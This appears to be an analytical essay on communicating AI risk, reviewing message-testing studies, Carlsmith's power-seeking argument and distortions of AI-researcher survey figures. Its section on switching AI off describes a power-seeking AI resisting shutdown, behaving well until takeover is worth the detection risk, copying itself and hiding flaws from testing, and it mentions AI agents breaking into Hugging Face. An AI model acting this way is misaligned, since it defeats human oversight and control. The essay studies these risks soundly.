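The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is advice for people who want the public to see AI as a matter of social justice. FrameWorks is a nonprofit that advises other nonprofits on "what to say, how to say it, and what to leave unsaid". It recommends saying that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases, that powerful companies control it, and that it harms Black, Brown and low-income communities in particular.

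According to the FrameWorks Institute's May 2026 methods supplement, 8,255 people in the United States took part in the research. Most of them (7,867 adults) took part in three online experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. They rated statements about AI after reading a short message, or no message if they were in the control group. The rest took part in a pilot survey, focus groups or short interviews, the last of them in August 2024.

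The effects were small. A message that AI echoes the interests of powerful people raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% compared with the control group. An "echo" message that left out power raised it by only 1.75%. Belief that AI is unbiased fell by about 4% with the amplification metaphor.

Unlike the Seismic survey, these experiments included questions meant to measure understanding, such as whether AI results are always accurate. But the experiments couldn't detect an error in the messages themselves, and one of the institute's examples seems to contain one. It describes an insurer that uses AI to decide who gets extra care. Because less money has been spent on Black patients in the past, the AI labels them high risk, and they miss out on the extra care. The risk label appears to be backwards. When a program gives extra care to those at highest risk, low past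 spending harms sick patients by making them look healthy, so the AI labels them low risk. The institute used a longer version of the example in its focus groups and reports that participants agreed AI should not cause harm, a conclusion they could reach without a correct account of how the harm happens.

### How a definition can settle the question of takeover

The FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to start by defining AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data", and then to add that AI isn't aware or conscious in the way humans are.

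Part of the reason is that these definitions make people less afraid of AI. The institute writes that the basic definition helps correct the idea of AI as "an intelligent being that poses an existential threat" and helps people see it as something humans control. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. When they read that it isn't conscious, they seemed reassured, and the conversation moved on from what the institute calls "unrealized dystopian concerns".

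Both parts of the definition are defensible. Today's AI systems do learn from patterns in data, and few experts would claim that they are conscious as humans are. But neither part implies that AI cannot take over. To reach that conclusion, a listener needs another premise:

1. AI finds patterns in data and isn't conscious.
2. Anything like that will stay under human control.
3. So AI will not take over.

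The communicator states only the first step. Listeners add the second themselves, perhaps without noticing, so nobody has to defend it, even though specialists disagree about it. Carlsmith's APS systems must plan and understand power, but neither ability obviously requires consciousness. As far as anyone knows, a chess program can plan its moves and beat people without being aware of anything.

The phrase "identifying patterns" doesn't rule out planning either. A brain is a network of cells that exchange signals, but that description doesn't imply that people can't plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also learned from patterns in data. Someone might have good reasons to think a takeover very unlikely, such as confidence that companies will test their systems thoroughly. The definition includes none of these reasons, so a listener who finds it reassuring has no argument to check.

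The FrameWorks Institute built the same assumption into its measurements. Its measure of "misconceptions" included the statement "AI can develop a consciousness", and it counted agreement as a mistake, although whether AI can is an open question in philosophy and science. A participant who became more certain that AI could never be conscious therefore appeared to understand AI better.

The pilot survey that helped select the definition had other weaknesses. Its 250 participants rated nine statements before and after reading one of five definitions. All five described AI as finding patterns or connections in data, so the survey could not show that this approach works better than a different one. It also had no control group, so any change in ratings may have come partly from seeing the same statements twice. Only 21% of participants said their understanding had changed.

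The reports that participants felt calmer come from six focus groups of six people each and from the interviews. The large experiments measured views on bias, regulation and whether AI needs humans, but not on takeover, so nobody knows how large the calming effect is. Those experiments ended in March 2023, before most people had encountered AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. "A computer process that identifies patterns" is a less helpful description of these agents.

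The institute acknowledges that telling people that AI works with data and lacks human awareness might strengthen the belief that AI is objective and free of error. It therefore recommends explaining in the same message how people take part in building AI and how data can be biased. The definition alone did not get participants to see that AI can be biased. The institute also concedes that the definition leaves out technical nuances. But it lists the reassurance about takeover among the benefits and does not discuss the possibility that this reassurance could be wrong.

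### Three results that don't compete

The table compares how researchers tested each choice of outcome.

| Outcome | Tested by | Interest | What participants did | Measured understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Rethink Priorities | Wants to improve communication about AI risk | Agreed or disagreed with one sentence; some explained why | Only indirectly, through the explanations |
| Jobs and children | Trippenbach and colleagues | Want the public to demand regulation | Chose the most and least compelling messages | No |
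| Bias | FrameWorks Institute | Wants the public to see AI as a matter of justice | Rated statements about AI after reading a message | Yes, but with disputed answers |

The 59% agreement on extinction in one study doesn't contradict its last-place ranking in another. Most people would probably agree that governments should prepare for earthquakes but still find a message about their rent more compelling. The Seismic survey included inequality among its six themes but not bias, and FrameWorks didn't test its messages against messages about jobs or extinction. Nobody has shown whether messages about bias, jobs or extinction have the greatest effect on the public, or which give people the best idea of what AI might do.

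### Judging AI by its electricity use

People who hear about one effect may also draw conclusions about the others. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) provide the clearest evidence of this in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They are economists at Canadian universities. Public research money funded their study, and they were not promoting a view of AI.

In one experiment, 2,142 Americans were randomly assigned to read a positive text about AI and the environment, a negative one, or nothing. The positive text said AI could reduce energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050. The negative text said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Half of the readers saw the information credited to a scientist and half to the news media, but the source made almost no difference.

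Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The average rating without a text was 8.5. The positive paragraph raised it by about 21 points, and the negative paragraph lowered it by about 29, to below zero.

Both texts could be accurate, because one is about what AI might save in buildings and the other is about the power AI consumes. To judge the overall effect, readers would need both figures in the same units and over the same period. Both claims also depend heavily on their conditions. The positive text mentions a cut of up to 90% in carbon emissions, but only if countries also adopt energy efficiency policies and low-carbon power, and those measures could account for much of the cut without AI.

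The negative text was only about electricity and emissions, but it also lowered readers' expectations of AI's effect on humanity as a whole, by 10.5 points on the same scale. The positive text had no such effect on expectations for humanity, but it made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, even though it was about heating and cooling buildings. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers put very different technologies into a single category called "AI".

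Opinions on policy also changed, but less. The negative text increased support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by 5.4 points, and the positive text increased support for subsidising AI in heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points.

The researchers checked that people had understood whether their text was positive or negative, but not whether they had understood the overall balance. Readers of every version rated their own knowledge of the subject about 4 or 5 points lower than people who had read nothing. The easiness effect would suggest the opposite, but these texts were full of figures and units such as terawatt-hours, which may have made people notice how little they knew.

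### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

If people generalise from one danger to AI as a whole, a warning about extinction might make them more worried about other harms. Many critics instead hold the distraction hypothesis, which says that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also complained that superintelligence drew attention away from AI's opportunities and from critical and diverse voices.

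Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about existential threats, another saw five about immediate harms, and another saw five about benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

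Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits in up to three ways. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause the outcome or be able to cause it. "Likelihood" was the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how headlines about existential threats changed the ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. If those headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the changes should be negative. The adjusted p-values account for the number of hypotheses tested, and a result conventionally counts as statistically significant if the value is below 0.05.

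| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one result suggests that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, and it narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared in the larger third experiment. The only significant result on distraction points the other way. The headlines did lead participants to rate AI as more capable of causing existential risks, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, so people had evidently taken them in. In every group of the third experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of causing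 immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

The paper's title is still firmer than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is weaker than showing that it doesn't happen. Hoes is closer to the results in the University of Zurich's press release, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. She doesn't seem to have wanted to defend warnings about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that she announced the finding with a reference to "sci-fi doom".

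The experiments measured people's immediate reactions to a few headlines, not what they understood or what they thought after months of news coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between dangers, since they could give every one a ten. One result suggests the scales captured seriousness poorly. People rated the impact of existential risks and immediate harms about the same, which is strange if they were thinking literally about the end of humanity.

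The most important reply to Hoes and Gilardi is that a person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about biased software, but institutions have limited funding, news space and time for legislation. A newspaper has one front page, a foundation has a fixed budget, and a parliament can pass only so many laws in a year. Readers could remain just as worried about bias while officials spent all their time on extinction. The critics were often talking about institutional attention, which an experiment with headlines cannot test.

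Events in 2023 only partly support the claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. But the British government's AI Safety Summit in November devoted three of its four roundtables on risk to subjects related to existential risk. Its organisers argued that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Nobody knows what any of these institutions would have done without the warnings about extinction.

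Examples of social injustice could also distract from the risk of extinction. The FrameWorks Institute found in its focus groups that these examples shifted the conversation away from AI as an existential threat and towards preventing harm, and it recommends them partly for that reason. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility could complain about this shift, just as *Nature*'s editors complained about talk of doomsday.

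### Several harms in one message

A communicator can also keep several outcomes and put them in order. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to do this. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down to show their reaction while they listen. Engagious, which tests messages on focus groups, held two rounds, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

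Engagious recommends a message that begins with current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. The message then moves to emerging problems, using the attack on Hugging Face as the example, and to future ones, such as people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI threatening people by itself. It ends with proposals for regulation, such as government testing and a "kill switch". The company had expected that talking about present concerns would earn speakers the credibility to introduce catastrophic risks.

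This was not enough in July. That version justified worrying about a catastrophe by saying that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that many people were horrified, as Trippenbach and colleagues' reply about nuclear war would lead one to expect. Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages nine months before the attack, so existential risk, which scored poorly then, might score differently today.

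The evidence is thin, however. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or any dial scores, and doesn't name a client. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and added an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement. The company was looking for a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". It also tested an optimistic script for the other side, but judged that script's arguments weak. It measured people's reactions but didn't measure what they had understood.

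A message in this order covers a wider range of harms than a sentence about extinction or a leaflet about jobs. But the parts support one another less than the order suggests. A speaker who is right about jobs may deserve more trust in general, but job losses are not evidence that AI will escape human control. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence, because AI agents did act without permission. It doesn't show that they would try to take over the world, or that they could do it. Engagious writes that what had been "conjecture" in July had become "reality" by August, but this is true only of the break-in.

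Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If that is generally true, a campaigner who wants only those policies could leave extinction out and lose little support. Someone who wants the public to know why many specialists are worried would still need to mention it.

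## Shortening the argument

Explaining how AI could cause extinction takes several steps, and a short message has room for only some of them. A speaker can cut premises, the conditions that limit them, or the objections that a careful listener would raise. Some cuts make the danger sound greater than the full argument implies, and others remove the step that a doubtful listener needed to hear.

### What happens to the number

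In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises. The first is that people will be able to build powerful planning systems by 2070, and the last is that losing power to them would be an existential catastrophe. Dropping a premise but keeping the conclusion in effect sets that premise's probability to 1. The table shows how this changes Carlsmith's product and the product of the superforecasters' median answers.

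| Version | Carlsmith's figures | Carlsmith's result | Superforecasters' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six premises | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 | about 5% | 0.2% |
| Without the last premise | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 | about 5% | 0.5% |
| First two taken as given | 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 | about 10% | 0.3% |
| Only the first three, the rest treated as certain | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 | about 21% | 42% |

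This matters even if the speaker doesn't mention a number. Suppose someone says that companies will be able to build such systems, that they have every reason to, that safe ones are much harder to build, and that humanity will therefore lose everything. A listener who shares Carlsmith's view of the first three steps, and doesn't notice that later steps are missing, should give the conclusion four times the probability that Carlsmith did. A listener who thinks like the superforecasters should give it about 200 times the probability that they did, because nearly all their doubts are about the steps that the speaker left out.

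Dropping a premise divides the result by that premise's probability. Cutting the premise Carlsmith put at 95% therefore barely changes the result, while cutting either of those he put at 40% multiplies it by 2.5. A writer short of space could start by cutting premises the audience already accepts, but those differ between audiences. The superforecasters gave only 40% to the last premise, the one Carlsmith put at 95%, so cutting it more than doubles their figure.

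Taking premises as given is fine if the speaker says so. "If people can build these systems and have strong incentives to, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is about 10%" accurately states Carlsmith's 2021 view. Without the "if", the 10% is double his overall estimate of about 5%. A reader who now considers the first two premises settled may find the 10% more useful, but should also reconsider the other premises, since Carlsmith chose their probabilities before seeing how AI would develop.

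Merging premises also shortens the argument, without treating any of them as certain. Carlsmith's three-premise version does this and still gives about 5%. He left out incentives and lowered the next premise from 40% to 35%, because an unsafe system is less likely to seem worth deploying without strong incentives. He then combined the last three premises, which multiply to about 25%, into one at 20%. The reader gets roughly the same total but can no longer see which step Carlsmith doubted most.

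Shortening a reassuring argument makes it sound weaker, the opposite of what happens with a warning. In his appendix, Carlsmith restates the case as six reasons why this catastrophe might not happen, any one of which would be enough to prevent it. For example, he gives a 60% chance that safe systems will not be much harder to build, if people can build such systems and have strong incentives to. All six reasons together make him about 95% confident that humanity will avoid the catastrophe, but the first three alone would give only 79%. A sceptic who gives only one reason for calm may therefore understate the case.

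Shortening an argument can remove conditions even more easily than premises, because a condition is often only part of a sentence. Carlsmith's third premise compares safe systems with unsafe ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy". If this is shortened to "safe AI is very hard to build", readers may reply that nobody would buy an obviously unsafe AI. The missing condition answers this objection, since buyers might not be able to tell that the AI was unsafe. The condition is also where the premise is vulnerable, because Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many safety problems in advance unless the system is actively hiding them, and he is unsure how common such deception would be.

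### "Why not switch it off?"

Many people who hear that an AI might become very capable while pursuing the wrong aims will ask why nobody would switch it off. A short version of the argument that doesn't explain this is likely to fail, however alarming it sounds.

The first part of the answer is instrumental convergence, which means that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it.

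This gives the system a motive to resist, but a motive isn't enough. Carlsmith's discussion of premises 4 and 5 adds several reasons why people might fail to act in time:

- A system with long-term aims may behave well for years after its release, because seizing power isn't yet worth the risk of detection. Until then nobody has a reason to switch it off.
- Precautions cost money and performance, so careful companies and countries may fall behind careless ones.
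- A system may have made so many copies of itself that no single switch remains.

A version that stops after premise 3 leaves all of this out. It gives the highest number in the table, but it may persuade fewer people than the whole argument would, because it doesn't answer their first question.

Carlsmith thinks an AI that seeks power would still be a long way from getting it. It would need some mixture of secrecy, computing power, money, and human workers or automated factories, and people would be trying to deny it these things. After a serious incident, they might also recall products, pass laws or ban some systems. Saying that nobody could switch the system off would therefore overstate his argument. A fair short answer to the question is that the system would have reasons to prevent people from switching it off, and that they might act too late.

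The objection is common among experts too. In Field's survey, 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, against 41% of the rest. This gap is weak evidence that the 41% simply hadn't heard the missing premise, because the first group had only about 25 people and the sample included AI safety researchers, who rejected the statement more firmly than anyone else. People can also know the term without knowing whether an off switch would work.

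Experts also noticed gaps in the short passages that Field gave them. One objected that a passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and wrote that by the same logic transistors would eventually become smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than any atom. The objection is that the passage gives no reason to think the trend will continue, and a passage that takes a few minutes to read has little room for one.

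### Eleven short arguments

Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested how the public reacts to very short versions of the case for AI risk. They surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds in 2024, 500 of them in the main round. The results appear in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop and affect the world. Grace and Young called the survey a "small and scrappy poll" and did no careful analysis or error checking.

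Each participant first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. The average answer was 24% and the median 11%. The participant then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

In AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the argument closest to Carlsmith's has four sentences. It predicts that people will build AI agents that pursue goals by themselves, but will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The agents will be very competent and so gain the power to achieve their goals, and AI will therefore control the future, against human interests. The argument gives no probabilities and doesn't explain why people wouldn't correct the agents. Three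 counterarguments follow without replies: AI may not tend to have bad goals, competence may not defeat every other kind of power, and the argument seems to apply equally to corporations.

In the first round, Grace and Young showed people counterarguments alongside the arguments. Afterwards 21 people gave a lower probability, 7 gave a higher one and 12 gave the same one. Many of those who lowered their probability said they had found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young suspected that the counterarguments had caused the drop and removed them for two later rounds, including the main one. Probabilities rose overall in both. In the main round, 20% of people raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average increase for the real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points.

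That increase is small, and the evidence for it is not strong. If the people who moved had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap at least as wide as the one between 20% and 15% would still appear in roughly 6% of surveys this size. The drop in the first round is harder to attribute to chance, even though only 40 people took part. But each round had different participants, and Grace and Young did not randomly assign them to see the counterarguments. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

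The results also depended on how people answered. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and others clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People with buttons gave lower probabilities from the start. Young suggested that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. To calculate averages, Grace and Young treated each range as roughly its geometric mean, which for 5–25% is about 11%. An average change of 1.3 points is small compared with the effects of choices like these.

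### Music and expert opinion

The eleventh argument, a control, said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music, though Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. People found it the third most compelling argument, even though it ranked third from last at raising their probabilities. AI Impacts calls this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can tell real arguments from noise.

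Participants may instead have understood the text well enough but answered a different question from the one Grace and Young had in mind. AI probably will contribute to music, so they may have rated how convincing that claim was and ignored its supposed connection with human survival. Either way, a high rating for an argument about extinction can't show that people saw how its premises support its conclusion.

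The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, which interested Grace because people constantly cite experts to justify worrying about extinction. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* states that the median members of several expert groups often put substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", on extinction or similar disempowerment. At least half of the participants had started at 11% or higher. A reader commenting on the results pointed out that such people may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' number. So the argument that looked least persuasive may have been one that people understood and accepted. The same statement could alarm an audience that had never considered the danger.

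Three arguments raised readers' probabilities most: people with much more power might choose a future others would find catastrophic, AI will speed up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events may move too fast for human choice. None of these depends on an AI with its own aims, so the question of switching it off hardly comes up. Arguments about AI as a second species or as a competent agent with the wrong goals came next. The exact order is unreliable, though, because the 500 people were split among eleven arguments, leaving only about 45 readers for each.

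### Why the survey can't show comprehension

Grace and Young asked people whether they understood the argument but didn't test their understanding. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, cut their probability from 26% to 0%, and commented that most people expect AI to be good for future technology. We can't tell from these three answers whether this person misread the argument or found it well made and remained hopeful anyway.

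A change in a reader's estimate of the risk doesn't show whether they understood the argument either. Someone can raise their estimate because they liked the tone or wanted to please the researchers, while someone who follows every step can lower theirs after deciding that the second step is false. Lowering it is also quite reasonable for a reader who expected the case for worry to be stronger than it turned out to be.

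To test comprehension, researchers would need to ask different questions. They could ask people to restate the argument, or ask whether it would still work if AI systems had no goals of their own. Someone who understood the four-sentence argument about agents would answer no to the second question, whatever probability they gave.

### Listing an objection and answering it

If the counterarguments did cause the drop, a speaker might conclude that they should leave objections out. Another reader of the AI Impacts results suggested following each counterargument with a reply instead. Psychologists have studied this choice for decades. They call a message one-sided if it ignores opposing arguments and two-sided if it discusses them. Two-sided messages vary widely.

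*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies). Across 42 studies, messages that tried to refute objections were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of 0.08, which roughly corresponds to persuading 54 people out of 100 instead of 46. Across 65 studies, messages that mentioned objections without refuting them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of −0.05.

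The AI Impacts format was the less persuasive kind because it listed the objections without answering them. The meta-analysis therefore supports Grace and Young's explanation, though it suggests a much smaller effect than 21 people going down and 7 going up.

Two decades later, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) combined all 107 results in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* and found an average correlation of −0.002. The positive and negative effects almost exactly cancel, since (42 × 0.08 − 65 × 0.05) / 107 is about 0.001. Someone who saw only the average would think that discussing objections makes no difference.

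O'Keefe and Hoeken also estimated that 95% of future studies comparing two-sided with one-sided messages should find a correlation between about −0.28 and 0.27. That range covers both kinds of two-sided message, so it doesn't show how reliably a refutation helps. But they found similar uncertainty for 28 of the 30 choices they reviewed, such as using humour or telling a story, and it remained when they looked at particular audiences and kinds of message. It is reasonable for a campaigner to answer an objection, but doing so may not work with a given audience.

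Their review also bears on cutting premises. Messages that spelled out their arguments were somewhat more persuasive than messages that left parts implicit (a correlation of 0.14), even though every extra premise gives a listener something else to reject. Messages with more evidence also did better than messages with less (0.23), and evidence was one of only two choices for which nearly all future studies should find an advantage in the same direction. These findings count against the idea that removing a step always makes a warning more convincing, though they don't come from experiments on AI risk and don't show that a longer text is always better.

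Answering an objection need not take much space. AI Impacts notes that the argument about competent agents seems to apply to corporations, which haven't destroyed humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contains a possible reply, which is that corporations consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to an organisation made up only of AI systems. Readers can dispute the reply, but including it lets them consider both sides.

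Treating this as a technique is risky, however. The studies in the meta-analysis measured how persuasive messages were with and without an attempted refutation, and a bad answer given confidently may persuade people too. When specialists have no good answer to an objection, a speaker who invents one misleads the audience more than a speaker who lists the objection and admits that it is still open.

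### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what happened when an audience heard a longer case and replies to objections. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models may be better able to understand what people want because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

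About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after survey answers of 89. They asked for the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Using the midpoints, that is a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the shift sound bigger than it was. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

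People who knew less about the subject moved further.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing before. Newcomers may have changed their views most because they had the most to learn, while people who had read the arguments had already taken them into account. Kestin and Soares suggest the experts may have been better able to weigh Kestin's objections, but only two experts changed their answers.

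People also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among those who had heard only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. The easiness effect suggests that a clear explanation may instead have led newcomers to overrate their ability to judge the subject. The survey had no questions about the content of the arguments, so, like the AI Impacts poll, it can't distinguish between these explanations.

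The design has other weaknesses, several of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of the respondents whose two surveys were matched already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who also answered the second. Although the survey was anonymous, some respondents may have felt pressure to report more worry after hearing a plainly worried speaker. Participants described their earlier knowledge only after the event, when an hour of unfamiliar arguments might have made them feel they had known little. The study had no control group that answered both surveys but heard a different talk or no talk. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

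Average estimates rose by 6 points after the hour-long Harvard discussion and by 1.3 points after the few sentences in the AI Impacts poll, but this doesn't show that the discussion was about five times as persuasive. The two groups answered different questions in different formats. Harvard participants had to assume that AI companies face little interference, which probably raised their estimates. The groups also started far apart, with medians of 50% at Harvard and 11% in the poll. The Harvard audience had spent an evening on the subject, and people who think harder about a message respond more to the quality of its arguments, according to *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*.

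The direction of the changes is just as hard to compare. There was a fall in the first AI Impacts round, which left objections unanswered, and a rise at Harvard, where the objections came with replies, much as the meta-analysis would predict. But the Harvard audience also heard a practised speaker make a much fuller argument in person. To find out how much the replies contributed, researchers would have to give similar groups the same argument with the objections left out, listed without replies, or answered.

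## How probabilities, conditions and dates change in retelling

Soares's audience at Harvard heard the argument from someone who had written a book about it. Most people hear a claim about AI risk at third or fourth hand, for instance from a friend who saw a headline about a post on social media. When one person leaves out a detail, everyone who hears the claim after them usually misses it too. The easiest details to leave out of a numerical claim are who made the estimate, what event it referred to, the date by which the event would happen, and the condition it depended on.

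### "Half of AI researchers"

AI Impacts, which ran the poll on eleven short arguments, has also surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The main questions about extinction ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differ in cause and time frame, and each participant is randomly assigned one of them. The table uses figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

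| Cause and period | 2022: answers, mean, median | 2023: answers, mean, median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 149; 15.7%; 5% | 1,321; 16.2%; 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 162; 20.5%; 10% | 661; 19.4%; 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 655; 14.4%; 5% |

The second row gives a reason not to treat these medians as measurements. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could end humanity, so extinction by that route can't be likelier than extinction by all routes together. Yet in both years, the median among people asked the narrower question was twice as high. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

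The slogan that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction comes from the second row, in 2022. It changed in two steps:

- In the survey, at least half of 162 people gave a probability of 10% or more to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment through loss of control.
- In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that a survey had asked more than 700 researchers about AI risk, and that half of them gave 10% or more. They kept the words about disempowerment. But 738 people took the whole survey, not this question, and the loss of control became "future A.I. systems" in general, for which the median was 5%.
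- The slogan turned half of the respondents into half of all AI researchers, turned "10% or more" into 10%, and left out disempowerment.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected in *Do half of AI researchers believe that there's a 10% chance AI will kill us all?* (2023) that very few people had answered the question. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, answers this kind of objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She explains that she gives most questions to a random subset of participants so that she can include more questions, and that such a subset is a fair sample of everyone who took part. I think she is right.

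With a random sample of 162 answers, the sampling error on a share near one half is about 8 percentage points either way. But the newspaper version is still wrong, because it attached the answers about loss of control to a question that other people had answered differently.

A larger worry is the low response rate. About 17% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied in 2022, and 15% in 2023. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, considered how large the resulting bias could be if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as unworried ones. In that case, if 40% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be (0.4 / 3) / (0.4 / 3 + 0.6), or about 18%.

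Grace thinks a bias that large is unlikely. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among participants who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Campaigners rushing to take part cannot explain that group's answer. But the same evidence shows that many participants answered without having thought much about the subject. A researcher for whom it has "come up in conversation a few times" does not have much expertise in it. Grace calls the figures rough estimates and values them mainly as evidence against the old claim that nobody who works in AI was worried.

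Other critics object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some made respondents assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. None of the three questions in the table mentions such machines, so the second criticism doesn't apply to them. He also said that few respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before they answer, which applies to all three. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions specify no mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had not invited authors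 from the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace replied that it is worth at least one survey to find out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern.

The article's headline says that the survey "exaggerates", but its subheading says only that the survey "may have been biased", and its text presents the bias as some researchers' concern.

News reports of the 2023 results made smaller errors, each of a different kind:

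- IFLScience called 5% the mean prediction. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers pulls it up.
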